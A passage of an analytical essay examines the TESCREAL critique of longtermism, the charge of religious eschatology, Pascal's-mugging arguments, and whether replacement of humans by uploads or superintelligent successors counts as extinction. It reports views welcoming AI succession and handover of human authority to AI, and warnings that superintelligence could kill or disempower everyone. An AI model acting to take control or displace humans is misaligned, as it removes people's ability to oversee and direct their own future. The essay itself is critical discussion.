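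Tirosh-Samuelson, a professor of Jewish studies at Arizona State University, made the fuller comparison in Zygon, a journal of religion and science, eleven years before the acronym appeared. She argues that transhumanism turns religious hopes into secular ones and treats technology as the means of salvation. She says it has a "strong eschatological impulse" like that of Judaism and Christianity, except that people bring about the end by their own efforts. Some of her evidence is historical. Julian Huxley called his outlook "religion without revelation" in the 1920s. The Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) taught that humanity should unite to raise the dead by scientific means, and the Russian Transhumanist Association later adopted his view. In other cases she shows only a resemblance, as with Kurzweil's speculation about using technology to resurrect his father. She allows that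 Kurzweil may not have known the details of Fedorov's theology.

Tirosh-Samuelson's article supports only part of what Torres says about religion. She divides transhumanism into a strand that aims to enhance people now, which she calls "straightforwardly secular", and a strand that looks forward to immortality in computers, which she finds apocalyptic. This independently supports reading the digital future as an eschatology, but not treating every transhumanist as a believer in one.

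Scholars disagree about whether to call even transhumanism a religion. Boris Rähme, whose work Horváth and Lovász discuss, points out that most transhumanists do not believe in anything supernatural, and prefers to call the movement an ideology. But according to Tirosh-Samuelson, Hughes urged transhumanists to regard their movement as a religion and to develop its symbols and rituals, so he probably did not see the comparison as an insult.

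Resembling prophecy doesn't make a forecast false, either. Torres also made an apocalyptic forecast in *A Harmful Idea*, putting the probability of human extinction per century at perhaps 15 to 25 percent and expecting it to grow. Anyone who dismissed predictions because they sound like prophecy would have to dismiss that one too.

The comparison is more useful for asking how people hold a belief. If someone accepts a forecast because it replaces a lost faith, as transhumanism once did for Torres, their confidence is poor evidence that the forecast is true, and worse evidence if they wouldn't change their mind when the facts changed. Torres makes a similar argument in *A Harmful Idea*. Donors had committed $46.1 billion to effective altruist causes, and Torres says that critics of the basic framework get none of it and that people who become critics lose their funding. This is partly why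 Torres calls the movement a secular religion. Torres also reports losing three collaborators who feared for their careers. Balwit disagrees, saying that prominent forums invite critics to speak and that longtermists often criticize longtermism. If Torres is right, the movement punishes dissent, but many political parties and university departments do too, and their behavior can be explained without a theory of religion.

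Technologists also make the comparison to attack each other. Religion News Service reports that after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", meaning people who warn that AI will kill everyone. AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack on Altman's home.

### Pascal's mugging and the "crazy train"

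Torres's fear that longtermist arithmetic could justify atrocities is a case of a more general problem with tiny probabilities. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. If you always maximize expected value, he can get your wallet by promising enough, even if you are almost sure he is lying. Say the wallet holds $100 and you give him one chance in 10²⁰ of keeping his word. A promise of $10³⁰ then has an expected value of 10³⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10¹⁰ dollars, so you should hand over the wallet. You can avoid this conclusion if your trust in him shrinks as fast as his promise grows, but maximizing expected value does not require this. Bostrom's calculation about future lives has the same form as the mugger's offer.

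Brennan says that longtermist philosophers regard such arguments as paradoxes and try to resolve them, and cites a paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. The paper better illustrates how hard the problem is, because Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory has to accept one of three unpleasant results: it requires you to give up a sure good for a minute chance of something vast, permits you to refuse a vast gain to avoid a minute extra risk, or rejects the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

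Balwit says Bostrom was one of the first longtermists to warn against simply following expected value. She also complains that Torres quoted him as making existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" but left out the words "for standard utilitarians". Torres answers in *A Harmful Idea* that their criticism is of the view Bostrom sets out, whatever he personally believes. That is a reasonable way to treat a philosophical argument, but less so when the quotation serves as evidence of what people in the movement want.

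Torres adds that longtermists are really facing Pascal's wager, in which the prize is infinite. Some physicists have speculated that a civilization might escape the death of this universe by tunneling into another, perhaps repeatedly, so there could be infinitely many future people. But this makes the calculation useless rather than more dangerous, because any chance above zero of an infinite prize has infinite expected value. An act with one chance in a trillion of success scores the same as one with nine chances in ten. Torres says nobody seems to be addressing the problem, although Bostrom has written a paper on infinite ethics.

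Effective altruists speak of "getting off the crazy train" when they stop following an argument because its conclusions have become too strange or terrible. Brennan gives a good reason for getting off before genocide. Human reasoning is fallible, so a person who concludes that a genocide is justified is far more likely to be wrong than right. But Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled place to stop, and says that everyone wants to change the subject when asked how they chose theirs.

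Brennan's reason also leaves the moral theory unchanged. Some effective altruists concede in their own discussions that this is a real problem, because if creating happy people is good, and a large enough good can override the rule against murder, then in some imagined case it would be right to kill people and replace them with happier ones. Torres thinks this discredits the theory, and writes in *A Harmful Idea* that a theory that implies we should kill babies has gone seriously wrong, even if practical considerations always stop us from doing it. Balwit, who is not a utilitarian, replies that every view about the value of future populations has counterintuitive results, and that longtermists need not be utilitarians. A longtermist who thinks murder is always wrong can consistently reject the killing.

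The problem also has a real version. If advanced AI might kill everyone but might also make a vast future possible, its developers have to decide how much risk to impose on living people for the sake of people who may never exist. An absolute rule against murder does not settle how much risk is too much.

Brennan's best evidence that longtermists resist the extreme arguments is their behavior. People who devote their careers to AI risk usually think the danger is far greater than one in a billion. They expect the technology soon, generally long before 2100, and think it could well kill everyone, so protecting people alive today is reason enough to act. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy also divide their money between charities that help people now and charities focused on the future. Brennan compares this to picking apples, where you get more by taking the low ones from many trees than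 by stripping the fullest tree.

The apple analogy explains mixed spending only if the future is not worth too much more than the present. With Bostrom's numbers, even the least cost-effective longtermist project would be worth more than all the malaria nets in the world. The mixed portfolios therefore suggest that funders do not act on his calculation, or that they hedge between different moral views. Either explanation helps Brennan's case. Torres said in *A Harmful Idea* that effective altruists were moving away from global poverty and toward longtermism, but gave no figures.

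Some people close to the movement share Torres's worry. Peter Singer, whose philosophy did much to inspire effective altruism, credits Torres with pointing out that longtermism can shrink present problems to almost nothing and give a rationale for almost anything that would help humanity survive and spread beyond Earth. The mathematician Olle Häggström worried that the same reasoning could justify a nuclear attack on Germany. Balwit says that Häggström supports longtermism and resents how Torres used the passage where he raised this worry. She sees his worry as a sign that longtermists can criticize themselves.

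Brennan concedes that effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of moral philosophy's conclusions, "and there, of course, comes the danger". The obvious example is Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud. Brennan answers that the movement universally condemned the fraud, and that every large movement contains people who do evil. Other effective altruists disagree among themselves about whether the movement's ideas contributed or whether he was an ordinary fraudster.

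Brennan also accuses Torres of asking for larger sacrifices than longtermists do. In 2021 Torres called on humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and elsewhere called for an end to economic growth. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, that 96 percent do today, and that growth is the only lasting cure for poverty anyone has found. This is a fair objection to those two proposals but a weak defense of digital posthumans, since a person can reject digital posthumans and still want vaccines and ventilators.

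### The ancestry of the critique

*The Great Idolatry*, a Substack essay, responds to TESCREAL with a rival bundle called "R9PRESENTATIONALism". Its letters stand for more than twenty labels, including "reparative", "embodied", "natalist" and "localist". The same writer's summary for effective altruists traces this outlook from Catholic and royalist Anglican polemics against Calvinism, through the Romantic reaction of the nineteenth century, to the environmental and anti-globalization activism of the 1990s. On this account, Torres and Gebru's claims about technological millenarianism echo an old Christian quarrel over whether history is progressing toward the Second Coming.

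The summary cites no sources for this history. When a reader asked how to check it, the author admitted the fault and promised citations in later posts. The author's one example is Richard Price, a Nonconformist minister who helped to bring Thomas Bayes's theorem about probability into print. Price thought the theorem supported the existence of God, and he saw human progress as God's plan leading to the Second Coming. His sermon in favor of the French Revolution provoked Edmund Burke's book against it. The example supports Torres at least as much as their critic, because rationalists prize Bayes's theorem as a model of good reasoning, and one of its first champions combined it with a belief in progress toward the end times.

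The new bundle also fits Torres badly, because it includes "natalist" and Torres has called for lower birth rates, in a passage that Brennan quotes. One reader asked whether it was satire. It works fairly well as a parody, because it groups people by distant intellectual ancestry and loose resemblance, much as critics say TESCREAL does. Even if Torres's ideas descended from those of royalist Anglicans, that would not make them wrong.

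## Whether replacement by digital minds is human extinction, and who wants it

Torres calls many people in AI pro-extinctionists, while most of those people say they are trying to prevent human extinction. Both descriptions can be accurate because the two sides use "human extinction" to mean different events.

### Terminal and final extinction

Torres distinguishes at least six kinds of extinction in their 2024 book, and their Truthdig essay *A Tale of Two Extinctions* explains the two that matter most here. In terminal extinction, our species disappears entirely and forever. Final extinction is terminal extinction in which we also leave no successors, such as genetically modified humanoids or superintelligent AIs. If we did leave such successors, our extinction would be terminal but not final.

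A few people want final extinction. Efilists (the name comes from "life" spelled backward) think all life should end because living things suffer, and Torres guesses there are a few hundred of them. Other people want terminal extinction without final extinction, so that something better can inherit the world. The philosopher Derek Shiller openly argues that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources.

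Most of the people Torres criticizes don't say anything like this. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, also for Truthdig, Torres argues that they obscure the issue by using "humanity" for our posthuman descendants as well as for *Homo sapiens*. In that broad sense, humanity would still exist if our species created posthumans and then died out. Torres's main example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Bostrom uses the broad sense openly, since his definition of existential risk refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. But Torres is probably right that most readers of a popular book take "human extinction" to mean the end of our species.

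### What happens if everyone uploads

Suppose uploading works, everyone alive freely chooses it, and no biological humans remain. This is a terminal extinction if uploads do not count as members of *Homo sapiens* and nobody ever brings the species back from stored DNA. It is not a final extinction, because the uploads are successors, so humanity in the broad sense still exists.

If uploads replaced every living human, whether anyone had died would depend on whether an upload is the same person as the original. Brennan told Religion News Service that Torres is entitled to believe that an upload with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences is "not Ozy", but objected to Torres's contempt for people who think otherwise. If such an upload would be Brennan, the species would have ended but all its members would have survived. Paleontologists have a similar concept, pseudoextinction, for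 a species that disappears by evolving into another. If the upload would not be Brennan, about eight billion people would have died and been replaced by software with their memories.

Copying makes Brennan's position harder to defend. Two computers could run the same upload, and both programs would remember being Brennan, but two separate minds can't both be the same person. Brennan could reply with the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories and character, even where strict identity fails. On that view, Brennan would have most of what they wanted from survival, perhaps through both copies.

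Torres does not seem to have answered Brennan on personal identity. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) comes closest. In it, Torres accepts that most TESCREALists want posthumans to be transformed versions of us, but still calls this pro-extinctionism because the posthumans would replace our biological species. So the loss Torres has in mind does not depend on whether Brennan survives.

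That position is consistent, but Torres then has to explain why losing the species would be so bad if all its members went on living. Torres writes that they value our species and think it should survive and flourish. Yet according to Wikipedia's article on Torres, they hold that human extinction would not be inherently bad if it happened without violence, for example through falling birth rates. Uploading by universal consent involves no violence, so Torres would have to object on other grounds. They could deny that uploading is survival, or doubt that everyone would choose it.

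### When some people refuse, or the successors were never human

It is reasonable to doubt that everyone would consent to uploading. If one person in ten refused, about 830 million biological humans would remain, and neither kind of extinction would have happened. Torres calls the hope that they could keep living alongside digital minds the "coexistence view". Ben Goertzel, for example, has suggested that "legacy humans" might persist in the posthuman era. The opposing "replacement view" is that our species should disappear.

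Torres thinks it is totally implausible that humans and digital posthumans would coexist. Biological people would be obsolete and would consume resources that the posthumans believed they could put to better use, so Torres concludes that our species would "obviously" die out.

The argument about resources is weaker than it looks. Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilization that harvested nearly all the rest could leave the planet alone and lose very little energy. It might not do so, though. People have let many species die out that they could easily have saved. The outcome would depend on what the posthumans cared about. If they were uploads of the refusers' parents and children, they might care a great deal about the refusers, at least at first. Torres gives good reasons to worry about the refusers, but not to conclude that they would certainly disappear.

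Suppose next that nobody uploads, biological humans die out, and AIs with no human past inherit the world. In Torres's terms, this extinction would be terminal but not final, as it would be with universal uploading. But Brennan's reply doesn't apply here, because nobody survives in any form. Sutton and Faggella welcome such successors, at least under some conditions. Torres says that many people who hope to upload themselves strongly object to them, and expects more public arguments between the two groups.

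| What happens | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | Does "humanity" survive in the broad sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uploads by choice | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most people upload and a biological minority lives on | No | No | Yes |
| Biological humans die out and new AIs inherit the world | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Humans die out and leave no successors | Yes | Yes | No |

The third case also counts against Torres's claim that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction. In the disaster they warn about, a superintelligence kills everyone and survives us. Torres counts superintelligent AIs as possible successors, so this extinction would be terminal but not final, but it is what Yudkowsky most wants to prevent. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't concerned about being replaced by a better organism, but worried that "the organism won't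 be better". He cares whether the successors are good, which neither of Torres's two terms covers.

The terms also leave out how the change comes about. In a voluntary change, each person decides for themselves, though someone who can't earn a living without uploading is not very free to refuse. In a peaceful succession, people might have fewer children until only machines were left. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Torres quotes in the Truthdig essay on eschatology, describes a recent lunch in Palo Alto where young AI scientists said they would never have a "bio baby". Their reason was that parents become committed to their child, and commitment to the AI of the future matters more. In a forced replacement, somebody or something kills people who want to live, or deprives them of what they need.

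Hardly anyone would defend the last of these, and Torres's case against the other two depends heavily on the prediction that they would turn into it. The same prediction affects how many people Torres counts as pro-extinctionists. Torres uses the term "extinction neutralism" for indifference to whether our species survives once posthumans arrive, and says it is essentially the same as pro-extinctionism in practice. On that basis, Torres places nearly all TESCREALists somewhere between the two positions in the essay on the two extinctions. They include Toby Ord, who has written that fulfilling our potential would probably mean becoming something beyond present-day humanity. Torres acknowledges that Ord never says our species should then die out. If Torres's prediction is right, Ord is promoting a future that would end our species, but that doesn't mean he wants it to end.

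### Yudkowsky and the accelerationists

Yudkowsky made his best-known remark on the subject in a conversation with Faggella. He said he would "ultimately make that trade-off" if losing everyone alive were the only reliable way to get godlike superintelligences that still cared about each other and had fun. He added that this is not the trade-off we face. Torres reports this qualification, but writes in the essay on Yudkowsky and Soares that Yudkowsky would make the trade "happily", a word that isn't in the quotation.

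The remark shows that Yudkowsky thinks a universe full of caring, happy minds could be worth the loss of everyone alive, which many people would find appalling even as a hypothetical. But it isn't evidence that he is working toward that outcome. He campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence now, and Brennan describes him as one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met.

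Torres has better evidence from another conversation, in which Yudkowsky described the future he hopes for. He imagined "beings of light" having fun in a computing fabric powered by the Sun, and said this had always been the point for everyone who had been in the field a long time. He also questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children if transhuman children were possible, but he saw a case for letting people who already exist choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. That future is closer to voluntary change followed by an end to biological births than to a massacre. It could still be a terminal extinction, and it would be coercive if somebody had to stop people from having children.

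In the same conversation, Yudkowsky spoke of clearing all the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park. Torres calls this callous. But in the passage as Torres quotes it, Yudkowsky seems to be suggesting that the planet be preserved out of sentiment after people have moved into computers. It is unclear what would happen to people who didn't want to move.

Torres also cites a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs. According to the report, never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic", and humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. This supports Torres's complaint that readers of the bestseller could misread its call for delay as a call never to build superintelligence.

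The effective accelerationists, or e/acc, want no delay. Their movement gained ground in 2023, partly as a mockery of effective altruism, and its slogan became "let it rip". According to Religion News Service, the early e/acc website declared no affinity for biological humans or "the human mind structure" and promised to speed up AI "to preserve the light of technocapital". Torres's term "extinction neutralism" fits this clear indifference to our species. But the statement comes from one early website, and people who like the slogan because they dislike regulation may never have read it.

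### Musk's post and Alexander's letter

On October 5, 2026, Musk replied to an X user who had recalled his 2014 post, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he had recast his old warning but was still concerned about AI safety.

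Torres collected other reactions in the October newsletter post about war. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk, the richest man in the world, was ready to replace humans with machines, as Torres had long warned. Dean Ball of OpenAI read Musk as saying that we are building a successor species. Both readings are plausible given what a bootloader does, and "great success" is the kind of value judgment that Musk's earlier posts lacked.

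The post doesn't address what should happen to biological people afterward. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Musk recently repeated his view that humans will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence. This describes disempowerment, in which our species survives but no longer runs its own affairs. Musk has also backed technology to connect human brains to computers so that people keep an advantage. His remarks suggest that he would count a universe full of superintelligence as an achievement but has not settled on a role for humans in it.

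Disempowerment was also at issue in the argument over *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). In it, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander answered the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that superintelligence would want to kill everyone. The disputed passage contrasted two visions. Scientists could take the time to solve misalignment, or governments could ban smarter-than-human AI forever, which he wrote would consign us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

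One reader on X was shocked that AI safety people would prefer disempowerment in an AI utopia to ordinary human progress. Torres went further and classed Alexander as a pro-extinctionist like Yudkowsky. The passage doesn't support that, because someone can oppose a permanent ban on superintelligence and still want biological humans to live forever. In Torres's own paraphrase, the AI transforms "those who want to be transformed", so the change is voluntary. The charge of disempowerment has more support, because Alexander's letter recommends "Plan A", a proposal in the scenario *AI 2040*, and Torres says that in that scenario people willingly hand all power to trustworthy AIs.

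### The dispute over human control in November 2026

The disagreement reached the heads of the AI companies the following month. On November 25, Mills reported, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also described a slide from several years earlier, revealed in litigation, that summed up Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

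Amodei had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" we would want to turn decisions over to AI, though he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. He answered the article the same day. Castro's Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

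Altman called a gradual handover to AI a "terrible idea". On November 30 he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Their position is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders intend to replace us, but it doesn't rule out every future that Torres fears. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as human abilities grow. Altman has long hoped that people will merge with machines, and if "humanity" includes people who have merged, he could keep his promise about human control while biological humans dwindled.

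The November dispute was about who should be in charge, and nobody in it argued that our species should disappear. A person can want AI to run hospitals and governments so that biological people live longer. Torres would say that disempowered people eventually die out, but that repeats the earlier prediction about coexistence.

Public statements are also poor evidence of how strongly leaders hold a view. Mills reports that some privately worried that talk of handing over decisions was feeding a backlash against AI, which gave them a reason to praise human control whatever they believed. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for praising human control without changing much about what they build. A provocative remark on a podcast can also reflect little conviction. Private or anonymous remarks are less subject to these pressures but harder to check.

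A single quotation can still matter a lot if the speaker controls a company, as Musk does. A few people in such positions could shape the future even if nobody else agreed with them. But Shiller and Faggella, who say most plainly that AI should succeed us, have far less power. Torres's claim that Silicon Valley's pro-extinctionists have "enormous power" is therefore strongest for Musk. For most other leaders, the claim depends on counting as pro-extinctionists people who are indifferent to the species' survival, or who want a future in which Torres thinks it could not survive.

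### How many people want it

Lanier says he hears "quite a lot" that it would be good to wipe out people for the sake of AI. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a different attitude. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that humanity would end up permanently under the rule of an AI, he hoped a benevolent one. He said this was "not my preferred outcome" but much better than everyone dying. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo found that many people there saw yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better possibilities. Ball, who works for a competitor of Anthropic, gave Mills a similar account of AI safety circles. He called the expectation of a handover "extraordinarily common" there and said that only some people think it is good.

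These anecdotes suggest that resignation is common and enthusiasm less so, but estimating proportions would take a survey with the right question. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would either wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of disempowerment. Grace and colleagues asked how likely this was, not whether it would be welcome, and their question combined extinction with disempowerment, which need separating here. They also found that 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, which suggests that most of the researchers want to reduce AI's risks, but the survey didn't measure how many would accept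 a peaceful succession.

In the post about war, Torres writes that there are approximately 8.3 billion people on Earth and that approximately 8.3 billion of them do not want superintelligence or any other digital posthumans to take over. The second figure is the world's population, not a poll result, and rounding to the nearest hundred million could leave out up to 50 million people who disagree. Torres is very likely right that most people would reject a takeover. Torres also considers the reply that people would change their minds if they understood what was on offer, attributing it to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, and finds it highly dubious.

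But "taking over" is the least attractive description of this future, and people might answer differently about its parts. Somebody who would hate to live under an AI government might choose uploading over dying of cancer, or might refuse it for themselves but let their neighbor choose. A fair test of Torres's claim would need separate questions about uploading oneself, letting others do so, living under AI rule, and a world with no biological humans left. Respondents would also need to know whether anyone had been forced.
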